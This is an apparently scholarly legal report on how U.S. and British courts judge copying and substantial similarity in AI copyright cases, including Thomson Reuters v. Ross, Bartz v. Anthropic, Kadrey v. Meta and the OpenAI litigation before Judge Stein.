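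The other batch contained 2,830 headnotes. Both sides agreed that LegalEase had access to Westlaw and used it to make the memos. This did not prove that the drafters had copied any particular headnote, since they could have written a question directly from the opinion. But Ross's expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, had reported that the questions in this batch closely resembled the headnotes and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas treated her report as a concession of actual copying, then checked it by comparing each question with the headnote and the opinion.

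The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas made up an example based on the Supreme Court's *Feist* opinion. There, Justice O'Connor defines an original work as one the author created independently "(as opposed to copied from other works)" and with some minimal creativity. Bibas's imaginary headnote and memo question both leave out the words in brackets and add the phrase "for copyright purposes".

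The opinion serves as a control, as unseen text does in an experiment on memorization. Two people who summarise the same sentence will share many words without copying each other, so similarity between the question and the headnote proves little by itself. But if the question follows the headnote where the headnote departs from the opinion, the drafter probably worked from the headnote. Bibas called this strong circumstantial evidence of copying. In Latman's terms, he combined access with probative similarity. He found actual copying so obvious for 2,243 headnotes that no reasonable jury could disagree.

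Judge Bibas left the other 587 headnotes for trial. If the agreed use of Westlaw had been enough to prove copying, he would not have needed to compare any texts, and Ross would have lost on those headnotes too.

Bibas also had to decide whether Ross had trained its program on the memos. Ross's lawyer said the company had discarded some of them, but twice confirmed that it had used 80 per cent for initial training and 20 per cent to check the results. Bibas took him at his word and concluded that Ross had used practically all of the memos.

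### The same 2,243 headnotes, judged again

Substantial similarity was a separate issue. Bibas asked whether an ordinary user of headnotes would find the questions substantially similar to them, and he thought that he was such a user because he was a lawyer and a judge. Ross argued that headnotes have such thin protection that only a virtually identical question could infringe. Bibas did not adopt that test, but he agreed that a closer match is needed to infringe a work with less protected expression.

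He found substantial similarity for the same 2,243 headnotes, and in practice he applied nearly the same standard. He ruled for Thomson Reuters only where the headnote's language very closely tracked the memo question but did not track the opinion. Frank would have called this double-purpose evidence. Nobody owns what comes from the opinion, so when a question matches the headnote where it differs from the opinion, the match shows both that the question came from the headnote and that it copied something an editor wrote.

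The court made both findings by comparing the headnotes with Ross's training material, not with its answers to users. Comparing the headnotes with those answers would have helped Ross, since the program replied only with text that judges had written.

### Why the copying was not fair use

On fair use, Ross argued that it had copied headnotes only at an intermediate stage, to turn them into numerical data about how legal words relate to one another. It relied on *Sega* and *Connectix*, in which software companies had copied whole programs to build something else. Bibas admitted that this made the purpose of the use much harder to judge, but he distinguished those cases because they involved computer code, which the companies had to copy to reach ideas that nobody owned. Ross could have hired LegalEase to write questions without the headnotes.

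Ross used the headnotes commercially, to build a legal research tool that competed with Westlaw, so Bibas did not consider the use transformative, meaning different in purpose from the original. He counted the amount taken in Ross's favour because Ross's users never saw a headnote. But he gave more weight to the effect on the market, because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw and might also harm a potential market for legal AI training data. He noted that his ruling covered only non-generative AI.

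At both sides' request, Bibas allowed an immediate appeal on whether the headnotes were original and whether the use was fair. On appeal, Ross did not contest that LegalEase and its subcontractor had copied headnotes, or that Ross was responsible for what they did. The three appeals judges therefore had no reason to revisit the comparison of questions, headnotes and opinions. On 29 September 2026 they ruled for Thomson Reuters in the first U.S. appeals court decision on whether AI training was fair use. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

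*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the reasoning that the court released a day after its decision. The court found the headnotes original because an editor had to choose which points of law mattered and how to express them. It did not decide whether a headnote that only repeats a court's words would be original, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did that. Bibas had thought that even a word-for-word extract could be original, and compared the editor to a sculptor who chooses what to cut from a block of marble.

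On fair use, the judges accepted that training arguably had a slightly different purpose from showing headnotes to lawyers. But Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its training questions from the free opinions but chose the headnotes because they were quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying".

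The appeals court also disagreed with Bibas about the amount taken. Bibas, like the judges in the Google Books case, had focused on what reached the public. Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The Third Circuit answered that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. Under this approach, a developer whose product shows no part of the works may still lose on this point.

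The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the U.S. Virgin Islands, and most of the suits over generative models are elsewhere. Ross said in October that it would ask all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported.

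### How many ways are there to state a rule?

Critics object most strongly to how both courts handled merger. Samuelson explains in *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine* that the doctrine applies when an idea can, as a practical matter, be expressed in only one or a few ways. Protecting the words would then amount to protecting the idea, so courts treat the two as merged and protect neither. Ross argued that the doctrine applied to headnotes. Bibas rejected the argument in one sentence, reasoning that there are many ways to express a point of law from an opinion.

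The Authors Alliance, a non-profit group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, thought the trial judge was wrong. It wrote in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) that it was nearly impossible to find creativity in any individual headnote, since headnotes consist of copied judicial text and basic paraphrase. After the appeal, it argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the appeals court had also got merger wrong.

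The argument is that accuracy leaves an editor little choice, because a headnote has to state the law as the court stated it, and an editor who tries to be inventive will get the law wrong. Thomson Reuters's own rules support this, since editors are supposed to write clearly and concisely, keep to about 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language.

Bibas's method partly answers the objection. He ruled only on headnotes whose wording differed noticeably from the opinion, so each point could be expressed in at least two ways, the judge's and the editor's. But merger can still apply, because it covers ideas with only a few possible expressions. In Bibas's own example, a careful lawyer who had never seen the headnote could easily have written nearly the same sentence. The criticism seems right for headnotes that state a single familiar rule, and weaker for those in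 which the editor combined several passages or decided which facts to include. Bibas gave no sign of considering merger separately for the two kinds.

The dispute affects how far Ross's concession went toward proving infringement, because merger was one of the few arguments left that could have defeated the claim even though Ross had copied the headnotes. Without merger, Ross had to rely on fair use.

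### *Bartz* and the seven million pirated books

Judges in the Northern District of California ruled in two cases about generative models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online collections, including LibGen. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept the files in a permanent central library and trained its models on selections from that library.

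Anthropic had complete copies of the writers' books, so Judge William Alsup did not need to compare texts for substantial similarity. The writers did not claim that Claude had given any user an infringing passage, and Anthropic had installed software to filter out such passages. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if users had received infringing text.

Alsup judged the copies by why Anthropic had made them. He found the training copies fair use and called their purpose "exceedingly transformative", comparing the model to a reader who learns to write from books. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one that it did not distribute. But he held that fair use did not cover the pirated library. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, and buying a copy later did not remove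 its liability for the original download, though it might reduce the damages.

In July, Alsup allowed the three writers to represent the owners of other books that Anthropic had downloaded from two of the pirate collections. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. American law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. It released claims over the company's past conduct, but not claims about what its models produce.

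The copyright owners did not have to show that their books had affected Claude, or even that Anthropic had trained on them. The payments depended on which books were in the downloaded files, and those could largely be identified from lists of titles.

Plaintiffs seldom begin with such lists. The novelists Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan sued the chipmaker NVIDIA in 2024 over its NeMo Megatron language models. They relied on NVIDIA's statement that it had trained the models on a public dataset called the Pile. The Pile included Books3, the pirated collection, and the novelists said their books were in it. NVIDIA did not name any books, but its statement and the contents of the dataset are together good evidence that it copied each of the novelists' books. The novelists later alleged that NVIDIA had also contacted Anna's Archive, another pirate library, about getting access to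 its books. That is weaker evidence, since asking for access does not show which books NVIDIA copied, or whether it copied any.

### Copies left in the weights

In *Bartz*, the writers argued that Claude's models had memorized their books and therefore contained compressed copies. Alsup assumed this was true and still found the training fair, since no infringing text had reached the public. His ruling did not decide whether a model can be a copy, or what would happen if a company published a model's weights with no filter between the model and its users.

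The U.S. Copyright Office had considered that question in its report on training, released on 9 May 2025. It asked whether the weights had retained substantial protected expression, and it saw a strong argument that they had when a model produces text substantially similar to its training data. On this view, a company that took no part in the training might infringe just by copying or distributing the finished model.

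President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, a day after the pre-publication version appeared. She sued to keep her post and still held it in mid-2026.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, the evidence included experts' attempts to make Meta's Llama models repeat their training data. No prompt produced more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. This is consistent with what Cooper and colleagues found for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but their results for *Harry Potter* suggest that J.K. Rowling could have offered evidence of much more extensive reproduction.

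### Harm from books that copy nothing

Judge Chhabria, who had dismissed the claims about Llama's outputs in 2023, ruled for Meta on the claim over copies made for training. Meta had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. Alsup had treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use, but Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for, which he found highly transformative. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them, since file-sharing software can upload and download at the same time.

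The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing the books as training data. Chhabria rejected the first argument on the evidence and the second as circular, because whether Meta owed a fee depended on whether its use was fair. Alsup had also refused to count lost training fees, but Bibas had accepted that kind of harm in *Ross*.

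Chhabria thought a third argument, which he called market dilution, was much stronger, although the authors had hardly made it. A model trained on novels can help people produce an enormous number of new novels that copy no protected expression from existing books. If readers buy those instead, the existing novels sell fewer copies. In its report, the Copyright Office had given a similar example in which thousands of AI-generated romance novels reduce sales of the human-written ones the model trained on.

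Under this theory, the market effect that judges weigh in deciding fair use includes competition from outputs that would not infringe, so outputs can count against a developer even if none is substantially similar to the plaintiff's work. A developer could prove that its model has never produced anything like "Night Feed" and still lose, because the model floods magazines with other sad stories about watchmen.

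Alsup rejected the idea. He wrote that the writers might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write would lead to an explosion of competing works. Copyright does not protect authors from competition by people who have learned from their books, so the reader who wrote a comic novel after reading "Night Feed" owes its author nothing. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because one person using a model can produce competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would take to write them. He thought earlier courts had not faced the problem because no earlier kind of copying could flood a market this way.

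News and ordinary romance or spy novels also seemed to him more exposed to this effect than the work of famous writers. Readers would probably keep buying Agatha Christie's novels, but large numbers of AI-generated mysteries could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

The theory has a causation problem that neither judge's comparison resolves. If a developer removed "Night Feed" from the training data, its model would write about as many stories, about as well, and the author's sales would be no better. The harm comes from training on many books together, whereas an infringement suit is usually about particular ones. A court could ask, as courts often do in fair use cases, what would happen if every developer copied in the same way. That would make the theory workable, but the result would depend less on what the developer took from the plaintiff.

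The dilution argument failed for Kadrey and the other authors because they had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, while Meta's expert had found that releasing Llama 3 had no significant effect on sales of their books. Chhabria stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many cases, and that these authors had made the wrong arguments.

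The Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross* gives the dilution theory some indirect support. Ross's answers contained only passages from public opinions, and none could have infringed the copyright in a headnote. The judges still counted the harm to Westlaw against Ross, so they did not require the competing product to resemble the copied work. A generative developer could reply that Ross built and advertised a substitute for Westlaw, while a chatbot is not a substitute for any particular novel. A plaintiff relying on dilution would have to prove this more diffuse kind of competition.

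Copyright owners are nevertheless hopeful. Nine days after the ruling, Madigan (2026) argued for the Copyright Alliance that the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected parties to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

The reasoning about necessity may be more useful to AI developers than the reasoning about markets. Ross could have written its questions from free judicial opinions, but a company that trains a model to write fiction has no equally good free source of recent novels. It can argue that it had to copy the books, as Accolade had to copy Sega's code. The owners can answer that it could have bought or licensed them. That answer is hard to dismiss because Anthropic bought millions of printed books after downloading pirated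 ones. But buying a book does not by itself give a company permission to copy it for training, so the purchase price would not replace the licence fee the owners want.

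## 2025 and 2026: Rulings on what models produce

The writers who sued Anthropic did not claim that Claude had produced infringing passages, so Judge Alsup never had to compare its output with their books. The novelists suing OpenAI in New York also claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe. In October 2025, the judge compared two of those answers with George R. R. Martin's novels and declined to dismiss the claim.

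### A summary and an outline for a sequel

Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, has handled about a dozen combined copyright suits against OpenAI since April 2025. Newspapers, led by the *New York Times*, filed some of them. Authors including Martin, John Grisham and Jodi Picoult filed others and want to represent a larger class. The combined suits now include *Tremblay*, in which a California judge had dismissed the claim over ChatGPT's outputs in 2024.

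The authors alleged that ChatGPT could write accurate summaries of their books and outlines for sequels, but they attached no examples to their complaint. OpenAI argued that Stein therefore could not judge similarity. The authors filed examples in response to OpenAI's motion to dismiss, and Stein agreed to consider them because the complaint relied on them. At a hearing on 8 October, according to Banner Witcoff's *Authors’ Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*, OpenAI also argued that the authors had complained about the copying of works from the internet, not about summaries.

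The judge found the allegations of actual copying sufficient because the complaint "squarely alleges" that OpenAI had access to the books and that the outputs were based on them, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. On a motion to dismiss he had to assume that both allegations were true, so he did not need to look for similarities that would suggest copying.

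Stein then compared *A Game of Thrones* with one of the outputs, a detailed summary of the novel. He applied the Second Circuit's more discerning observer test, which leaves out the unprotected parts of a work. He thought such an observer could easily find substantial similarity, because the summary conveyed the novel's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original".

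The other output was an outline for a sequel to Martin's *A Clash of Kings*. A user had asked for a story different from the sequel Martin published, and ChatGPT proposed *A Dance with Shadows*, with a new claimant to the throne and a new kind of dragon magic. Those events do not occur in Martin's novels, but the world and most of the characters are his. Stein held that a reasonable jury could find the outline substantially similar in setting, plot and characters, according to *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI lawsuits.

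Two examples were enough for the claim to proceed. Stein did not assess the authors' other examples, which he called "significantly less detailed", and he expressed no view on whether fair use might excuse any of them. In *Tremblay* the judge had not examined any of the summaries individually.

### How much detail a summary needs

In April 2025, Stein had ruled the other way on summaries of news articles. He wrote that works are not substantially similar as a matter of law when they share only "general or underlying facts and ideas", and noted that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

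Those last differences cannot explain why Martin did better, because ChatGPT's summary is a tiny fraction of the length of *A Game of Thrones* and nobody would mistake its sentences for his. He did better because he had invented the events. Anyone may repeat a newspaper's report that an orchestra has appointed a conductor, but a lord's beheading in front of his daughters in a novel is part of what its author wrote. Judge Walker made the same distinction in the *Seinfeld* quiz case, where George's false career as a marine biologist was expression even though the quiz presented it as the answer to a factual question.

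Not every summary of a novel infringes. Learned Hand's method in *Nichols* was to look for the most detailed description that fits both works, then ask whether it is detailed enough to protect. An accurate summary is itself a description that fits both works, so the judge only has to decide whether it is detailed enough. One line about a watchman who keeps feeding a dead lion gives only the idea of "Night Feed", while a page that follows its events in order is much closer to a retelling.

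The Second Circuit had already held in 1993 that a guidebook to the television series *Twin Peaks* infringed by recounting the episodes in great detail, and it rejected the publisher's fair use defence. That precedent binds Stein and supports his ruling, although the guidebook was much longer than ChatGPT's answer.

In a later brief, OpenAI (2026) compared the summaries to those on Wikipedia and Goodreads. The comparison is reasonable, because if ChatGPT's account of *A Game of Thrones* could infringe, so could many encyclopedia entries, and their writers would have to rely on fair use. A judge could avoid that result by protecting plots only against much fuller retellings. Stein's ruling does not prevent this, because he decided only what a jury could find.

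OpenAI also argued that nobody who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* would settle for a short summary. This is a good argument on the market-harm part of fair use, but it doesn't show that the summary and the novel aren't substantially similar. A film is also a poor substitute for reading a novel, yet its producer still needs the novelist's permission. The argument is weaker still against the sequel outline, because copyright gives Martin control over sequels as well as copies.

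### Did the summary come from the book?

At trial the authors will have to prove what Stein assumed, that ChatGPT's outputs derive from their books. OpenAI has admitted less than the authors' description suggests. Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) states that the defendants "do not dispute that they copied Plaintiffs' works". In its own brief, filed the same week, OpenAI wrote that, only for the purposes of that motion, it does not dispute using "one or more" of the 212 books to pretrain "some" of its models. This concession doesn't connect any particular book with any particular model, so an author who has a summary written by GPT-4o could not use the concession to show that GPT-4o had trained on her book.

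OpenAI's account of its data makes the connection harder to draw. The company says that it used books from the pirate library LibGen only for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that it trained later models on other sources, including a huge public collection of web pages. Those pages include some or all of the authors' books, or parts of them, but also what other people have written about the books. In OpenAI's example, a model trained on thousands of reviews and blog posts about J. R. R. Tolkien's books, and short excerpts from them, may learn that Frodo Baggins is a hobbit with a magic ring. Martin's website links to other sites that summarise some of his novels chapter by chapter.

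So ChatGPT might have learned the plot of *A Game of Thrones* from the novel, from its fans, or from both. Which source it learned from matters less than OpenAI's example implies, because an indirect copy is still a copy. Jeff Koons infringed Art Rogers's photograph even though his carvers worked from a notecard and not from Rogers's own print. If a fan retells Martin's plot in detail and a model learns it from the fan, the plot still comes from Martin. The alternative to copying is independent creation, and no one thinks that ChatGPT invented the same families, murders and wall of ice.

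When an output describes an invented world in detail, its similarity to the original work proves actual copying without any admission. The admission would matter more if the output were general enough to have come from anywhere, but such an output would probably not be substantially similar to the work. An admission of use would not be enough for an author who wants to trace an answer to one particular copy, such as a file that OpenAI downloaded from LibGen. She would have to show that the file contributed something the reviews did not.

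She might do it with details that only readers of the book would know. Suppose that in "Night Feed" the watchman warms the meat under his coat before he puts it in the cage. Every reviewer mentions the lion, but none mentions the coat. A model that supplies the coat has probably trained on the story's text, whereas one that gives only details found in the reviews, and invents a wrong ending, probably has not. Judge Bibas reasoned similarly in *Ross* when he looked for memo questions that followed Westlaw's headnote and not the underlying court opinion. Methods that trace an output to its training data could help, though they measure influence and not the taking of expression.

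In its American suit against Stability AI, which it moved to California in 2025, the picture agency Getty Images relies on generated pictures that contain distorted versions of its watermark. Nobody making a picture independently would add Getty's name to it, so the watermark is strong evidence that the model trained on Getty's pictures. But the rest of the picture may look like none of Getty's photographs. The watermark then proves copying but doesn't show that the output took a photographer's expression. The four fictitious subscribers in Rural's telephone directory likewise proved that Feist had copied from it, but not that Feist had taken original expression.

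The user may also supply the material. If someone pastes a chapter into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, OpenAI's admission about training is irrelevant even if the summary is substantially similar to the chapter. The parties would instead argue about whether the user or the company made the copy. Martin's examples are stronger because the request for a sequel named his books and ChatGPT supplied the characters.

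### Systems that look the article up

The gap largely closes when a system fetches an article before answering. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief against the news publishers, describes how ChatGPT does this through a service called Browse. ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query and adds context. For example, if a user asks when a museum opens today, it searches for that museum's hours on that date. It receives a list of results with short snippets, selects the relevant ones, and may then request the pages. Browse extracts an excerpt from each page, and the model uses the excerpts to write an answer with links.

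Records of these steps can link an article to an answer or rule it out as a source. OpenAI says that in more than 96 per cent of the instances where the publishers accuse Browse of copying, it received only search results from Microsoft's Bing and never requested the article.

Even when the records show that the system read an article, a court still has to compare the answer with the article. Suppose a local reporter opens a story about a bakery fire by describing how the smell of burnt cardamom reached the courthouse before the sirens did. One answer states that the bakery burned down on Tuesday and that nobody was hurt. Another begins with the cardamom and follows the reporter's account paragraph by paragraph in slightly different words. The log is identical for both answers, but only the second copies expression the reporter owns.

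A group of publishers, including Advance Local Media and the owners of *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*, had answers of the second kind when they sued the AI company Cohere. Cohere relied on Stein's ruling about news when it asked Judge Colleen McMahon, who sits in the same court, to dismiss the claim over what the publishers called substitutive summaries. In *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* (November 2025), McMahon refused, because the publishers' examples went well beyond reciting facts. Some lifted phrases directly, and some followed an article's organisation, writing style and punctuation.

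Her ruling is consistent with both of Stein's. A paraphrase can copy protected expression from either a news article or a novel. Since nobody owns the events in a news report, its publisher has to rely on the wording, selection and order. A novelist can also point to the events of the plot.

OpenAI argues that Browse takes only facts, and that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. It also argues that the publishers gave it an implied licence. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, and OpenAI had announced how to block Browse, but the *Times* waited nearly a year to do so. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers deny that there was any such licence and argue that neither training nor retrieval is fair use.

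The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a position between them. In a brief supporting neither side, it argued that training the models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). This distinction is sensible because training spreads the influence of one page over billions of numbers and may leave nothing recognisable, while retrieval gives the model the page itself when it writes. Deciding whether a given answer reproduces the page still requires comparing the two.

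### Songs that are allowed to sound alike

Music generators offer the clearest test of what an admission proves, because their makers have admitted copying music on an enormous scale to produce more music. In June 2024 the major record companies sued Suno and Udio, whose products turn a written request into a finished song with vocals. Suno said in its answer to the complaint that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" ones the record companies owned. It described the data as essentially all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet.

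The record companies had generated songs that closely resembled famous ones, including Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", and printed the matching passages in their complaints. One output reproduced the singer Jason Derulo's habit of singing his own name. The record companies offered these outputs as probative similarity, meaning evidence that the AI developers had trained on their recordings, and did not sue over the outputs themselves. Suno's answer soon made this evidence almost unnecessary.

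They had good reason to stop there. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, which appeals courts disagreed about in the sampling cases, lets the owner of a sound recording control only copies that directly or indirectly capture its actual sounds and new versions that rearrange or alter those sounds. The right does not extend to an "independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the recording. A tribute band may hire a singer who sounds exactly like Michael Bolton, copy every drum fill, and sell the recording without the record company's permission.

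Suno and Udio argue that their models also make new sounds. The record companies can answer that nothing a model makes is "independent" of the recordings it was trained on, and that Congress wrote the exception for musicians, who have to learn the part and play it. Suno and Udio have the better reading for most outputs. In the statute, "independent" describes the making of the sounds, not how their maker learned, so a session guitarist who learned by playing along to records still makes independent sounds.

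That reading is less convincing if a model has memorized a recording and generates almost the same sound wave. It seems odd to call those sounds new just because a computer calculated them. The model has stored the recording, and playing it back recaptures the actual sounds at least indirectly. To tell whether that happened, an expert would have to compare the sound itself and not just the tune or style, because an ordinary listener could not always tell a recaptured voice from a good imitation.

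Section 114(b) also applies only to recordings. An output with the melody and words of "Johnny B. Goode" could infringe the copyright in the composition even if the singer sounds completely different. The section does not excuse the training copies either, because a downloaded file contains all the original sounds. Suno relies on fair use to defend those copies. Its argument resembles Accolade's in *Sega*, that it copied behind the scenes to make a product that does not itself infringe.

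The exception also complicates the argument about market harm. Large numbers of new songs could reduce what record companies earn from old ones, which is the kind of dilution that Judge Chhabria thought could defeat fair use. Suno can reply that Congress deliberately left record companies exposed to competition from imitations. The record companies can answer that Congress did so when an imitation required a studio and a band, and that it said nothing about copying the originals to produce imitations by the million. I expect a judge would find the record companies' answer harder to dismiss, because they are suing over the training copy, and section 114(b) does not cover its effects.

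Some of the parties have settled, Universal with Udio in October 2025 and Warner with both companies the following month. The settlements did not resolve what "independent" means.

### Characters that turn up uninvited

Film studios can sue over outputs that match no particular image, because copyright can protect a character apart from the scenes in which it appears. In a 2015 case about the Batmobile, the Ninth Circuit held that copyright protects a character only if it has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognisable whenever it appears, and is especially distinctive. Stock figures fail this test, and Learned Hand's earlier test likewise excluded a riotous knight.

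Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September. Their complaints show pictures generated by Midjourney beside official images of Darth Vader, Shrek, the Minions, Batman and other characters. The studios hardly need an admission to prove actual copying, because the generated pictures resemble the characters too closely for coincidence.

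Here too, it hardly matters which copy the model learned from. Midjourney's model may have learned Vader's helmet from film stills, toy catalogues, Halloween photographs and fan drawings, all of which derive from the films. The studios do not have to identify the picture that led to the output, because they are not claiming that the output copies a picture.

Midjourney can argue that its users choose to copy these characters, for example by typing "Darth Vader". Warner's complaint tries to answer this with a prompt for a classic comic-book superhero battle, which produced Warner's heroes without naming any of them. Since the prompt could not have supplied the characters, the result is evidence about the model, and it may make it harder to put all the responsibility on the user. Midjourney also relies on fair use, which a finding of substantial similarity would not settle.

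### Two arguments about similarity and style

Some scholars doubt that courts can rely on similarity as they did before generative AI. In *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024), Mark Lemley, who represented Meta for a time in Richard Kadrey's suit against the company, argues that users contribute mostly questions, while the system writes the answers. If copyright protects anything in the result, in his view, it will be the creativity of the question. Similar answers would then be poor evidence that one person copied another's question, and Lemley thinks courts may have to abandon the usual test for infringement or apply it very differently.

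Suppose two strangers each ask the same model for a sad story about a widow and a library, and both receive a story in which she keeps renewing her late husband's card. If a person had written each story, that shared detail would be good evidence of copying. Here it is weak evidence, because both stories came from the same model. In the terms of the cello-case example, the model has made a match without copying much more likely.

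This argument about probative similarity is sound in a dispute between two users of a model, but weaker against the company that built the model. When an author sues OpenAI, the common source is the defendant's own product, and the author can compare its outputs with those of a model that never trained on her book. The argument also doesn't affect improper appropriation, because a court can still ask how much of the expression in "Night Feed" a text contains, however the resemblance arose.

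*Elements of Style* (2024), by the copyright scholar Benjamin Sobel, argues that courts have found infringement based on similarities that most people would call stylistic, so it is too simple to say, as judges and developers often do, that copyright does not protect style. In 1987, for example, a judge found that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Ninth Avenue, in which a few Manhattan blocks fill most of the picture and the rest of the world shrinks behind them. The poster used the same idea looking east. The judge remarked that style is "one ingredient of 'expression'".

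If Sobel is right, a developer cannot dismiss a claim about a lookalike picture just by calling the resemblance a matter of style. But the Steinberg case doesn't show that an artist owns a style across all of the artist's work. The judge compared one poster with one cover, and they shared a layout, a viewpoint and details of the buildings as well as a whimsical style of drawing. A prompt that asks for something "in the style of" an illustrator often produces a picture that resembles her work in general but takes too little from any single work to infringe.

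Sobel's argument is most useful in intermediate cases, where a generated picture shares the manner and part of the composition of one identifiable drawing. A court that filtered out everything it labelled style before comparing the two could miss what the model had copied. The Second Circuit gave the same warning in its 1995 sweater case, and it applies to human copyists too.

### The motions before Judge Stein

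On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule without a trial that its training was fair use. The authors and the *Times* filed their own motions. The briefs contain the best public evidence so far of how often ordinary users receive copied text.

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the authors' books and found 14 instances of exact or nearly exact copying, a rate of 0.00007 per cent. All but two were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. The authors searched 108 million conversations and found 31 instances. In the news suits, OpenAI's expert found 24 instances in 20 million conversations. At the higher of the two rates for books, a billion conversations would contain about 700 copied passages, most of them a sentence or two long.

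These searches looked for matching words, however, so they would not detect either of the outputs that survived the motion to dismiss, a summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for *A Dance with Shadows*. OpenAI has good evidence that ChatGPT rarely reproduces the text of novels, but those figures don't measure how often it retells their stories.

The authors' expert tried to make the models reproduce text from their works and succeeded in 0.53 per cent of more than 5.3 million attempts, nearly always by giving the model a passage and telling it to continue. The longest result was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6 per cent of the novel, and OpenAI points out that the passage is also in Amazon's free sample. The news publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles the publishers sued over.

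The law professor Matthew Sag thinks such experiments should count for little. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argued that a court should measure how transformative a use is by what the system produces under realistic conditions. His argument is persuasive on fair use, which concerns what reaches the public. It would not help OpenAI against a claim that the model itself contains a copy, because the expert's 1,899 words are evidence of what the weights hold even if no customer would bother to extract them.

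The authors also offer evidence of intent. According to their Authors Guild brief, the researcher who led OpenAI's work on writing quality posted in 2025 that his goal was for the company's models to write the two missing novels in Martin's series. The post may affect how a judge sees OpenAI's purpose. But it does not show that any model has written such a book, so it gives a court no text to compare with Martin's novels.

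Neither of the main motions over books asks Stein to decide whether ChatGPT's answers infringe. The authors base their infringement claims on the downloading of their books, the copies made in training, and the distribution of copies. OpenAI says in a footnote that a claim about any particular output would need individual analysis, and that Stein can rule on training without that analysis. The authors may have avoided outputs because they propose to sue as a class, and the court would have to compare each summary with the book it summarizes.

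Replies were due on 6 November, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders that day. News publishers, record companies and screenwriters supported the plaintiffs, while library associations, technology companies and digital rights groups supported OpenAI and Microsoft. Rijo noted that OpenAI quoted the United States government, among other filers, in its favour. As of 11 November, Stein had not ruled on the motions. If he decides that training was fair use, Martin could still ask a jury to compare the summary and the outline with his novels.

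## 2000 to 2026: Britain, Germany and the European Union

An American jury that compares ChatGPT's summary with *A Game of Thrones* will ask how alike the two texts are. A British judge would ask what ChatGPT took from the novel and how important that part was to the novel. The difference is small in most cases, but it changes what a defendant gains or loses by admitting to copying.

### Stripes and flowers

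The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set out the method in *Designers Guild v. Russell Williams* (2000). Designers Guild sold a fabric called Ixia, with flowers scattered over vertical stripes. Russell Williams brought out a similar fabric called Marguerite and said its designer had worked independently. The trial judge listed seven similarities between the fabrics, including the rough edges of the stripes, the stripe colour showing through some of the petals, and the strong blobs of paint at the centres of the flowers. He thought the similarities were too great to be a coincidence and found that Russell Williams had copied a substantial part of Ixia.

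The Court of Appeal accepted that there had been copying, but it compared the two fabrics, thought they looked different, and ruled for Russell Williams. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Millett explained that a judge compares the two designs only to find out whether the defendant copied. At that stage the judge asks whether particular similarities are so close, numerous or extensive that copying is more likely than coincidence. This report calls such similarities probative similarity. The overall look of the designs does not decide the question.

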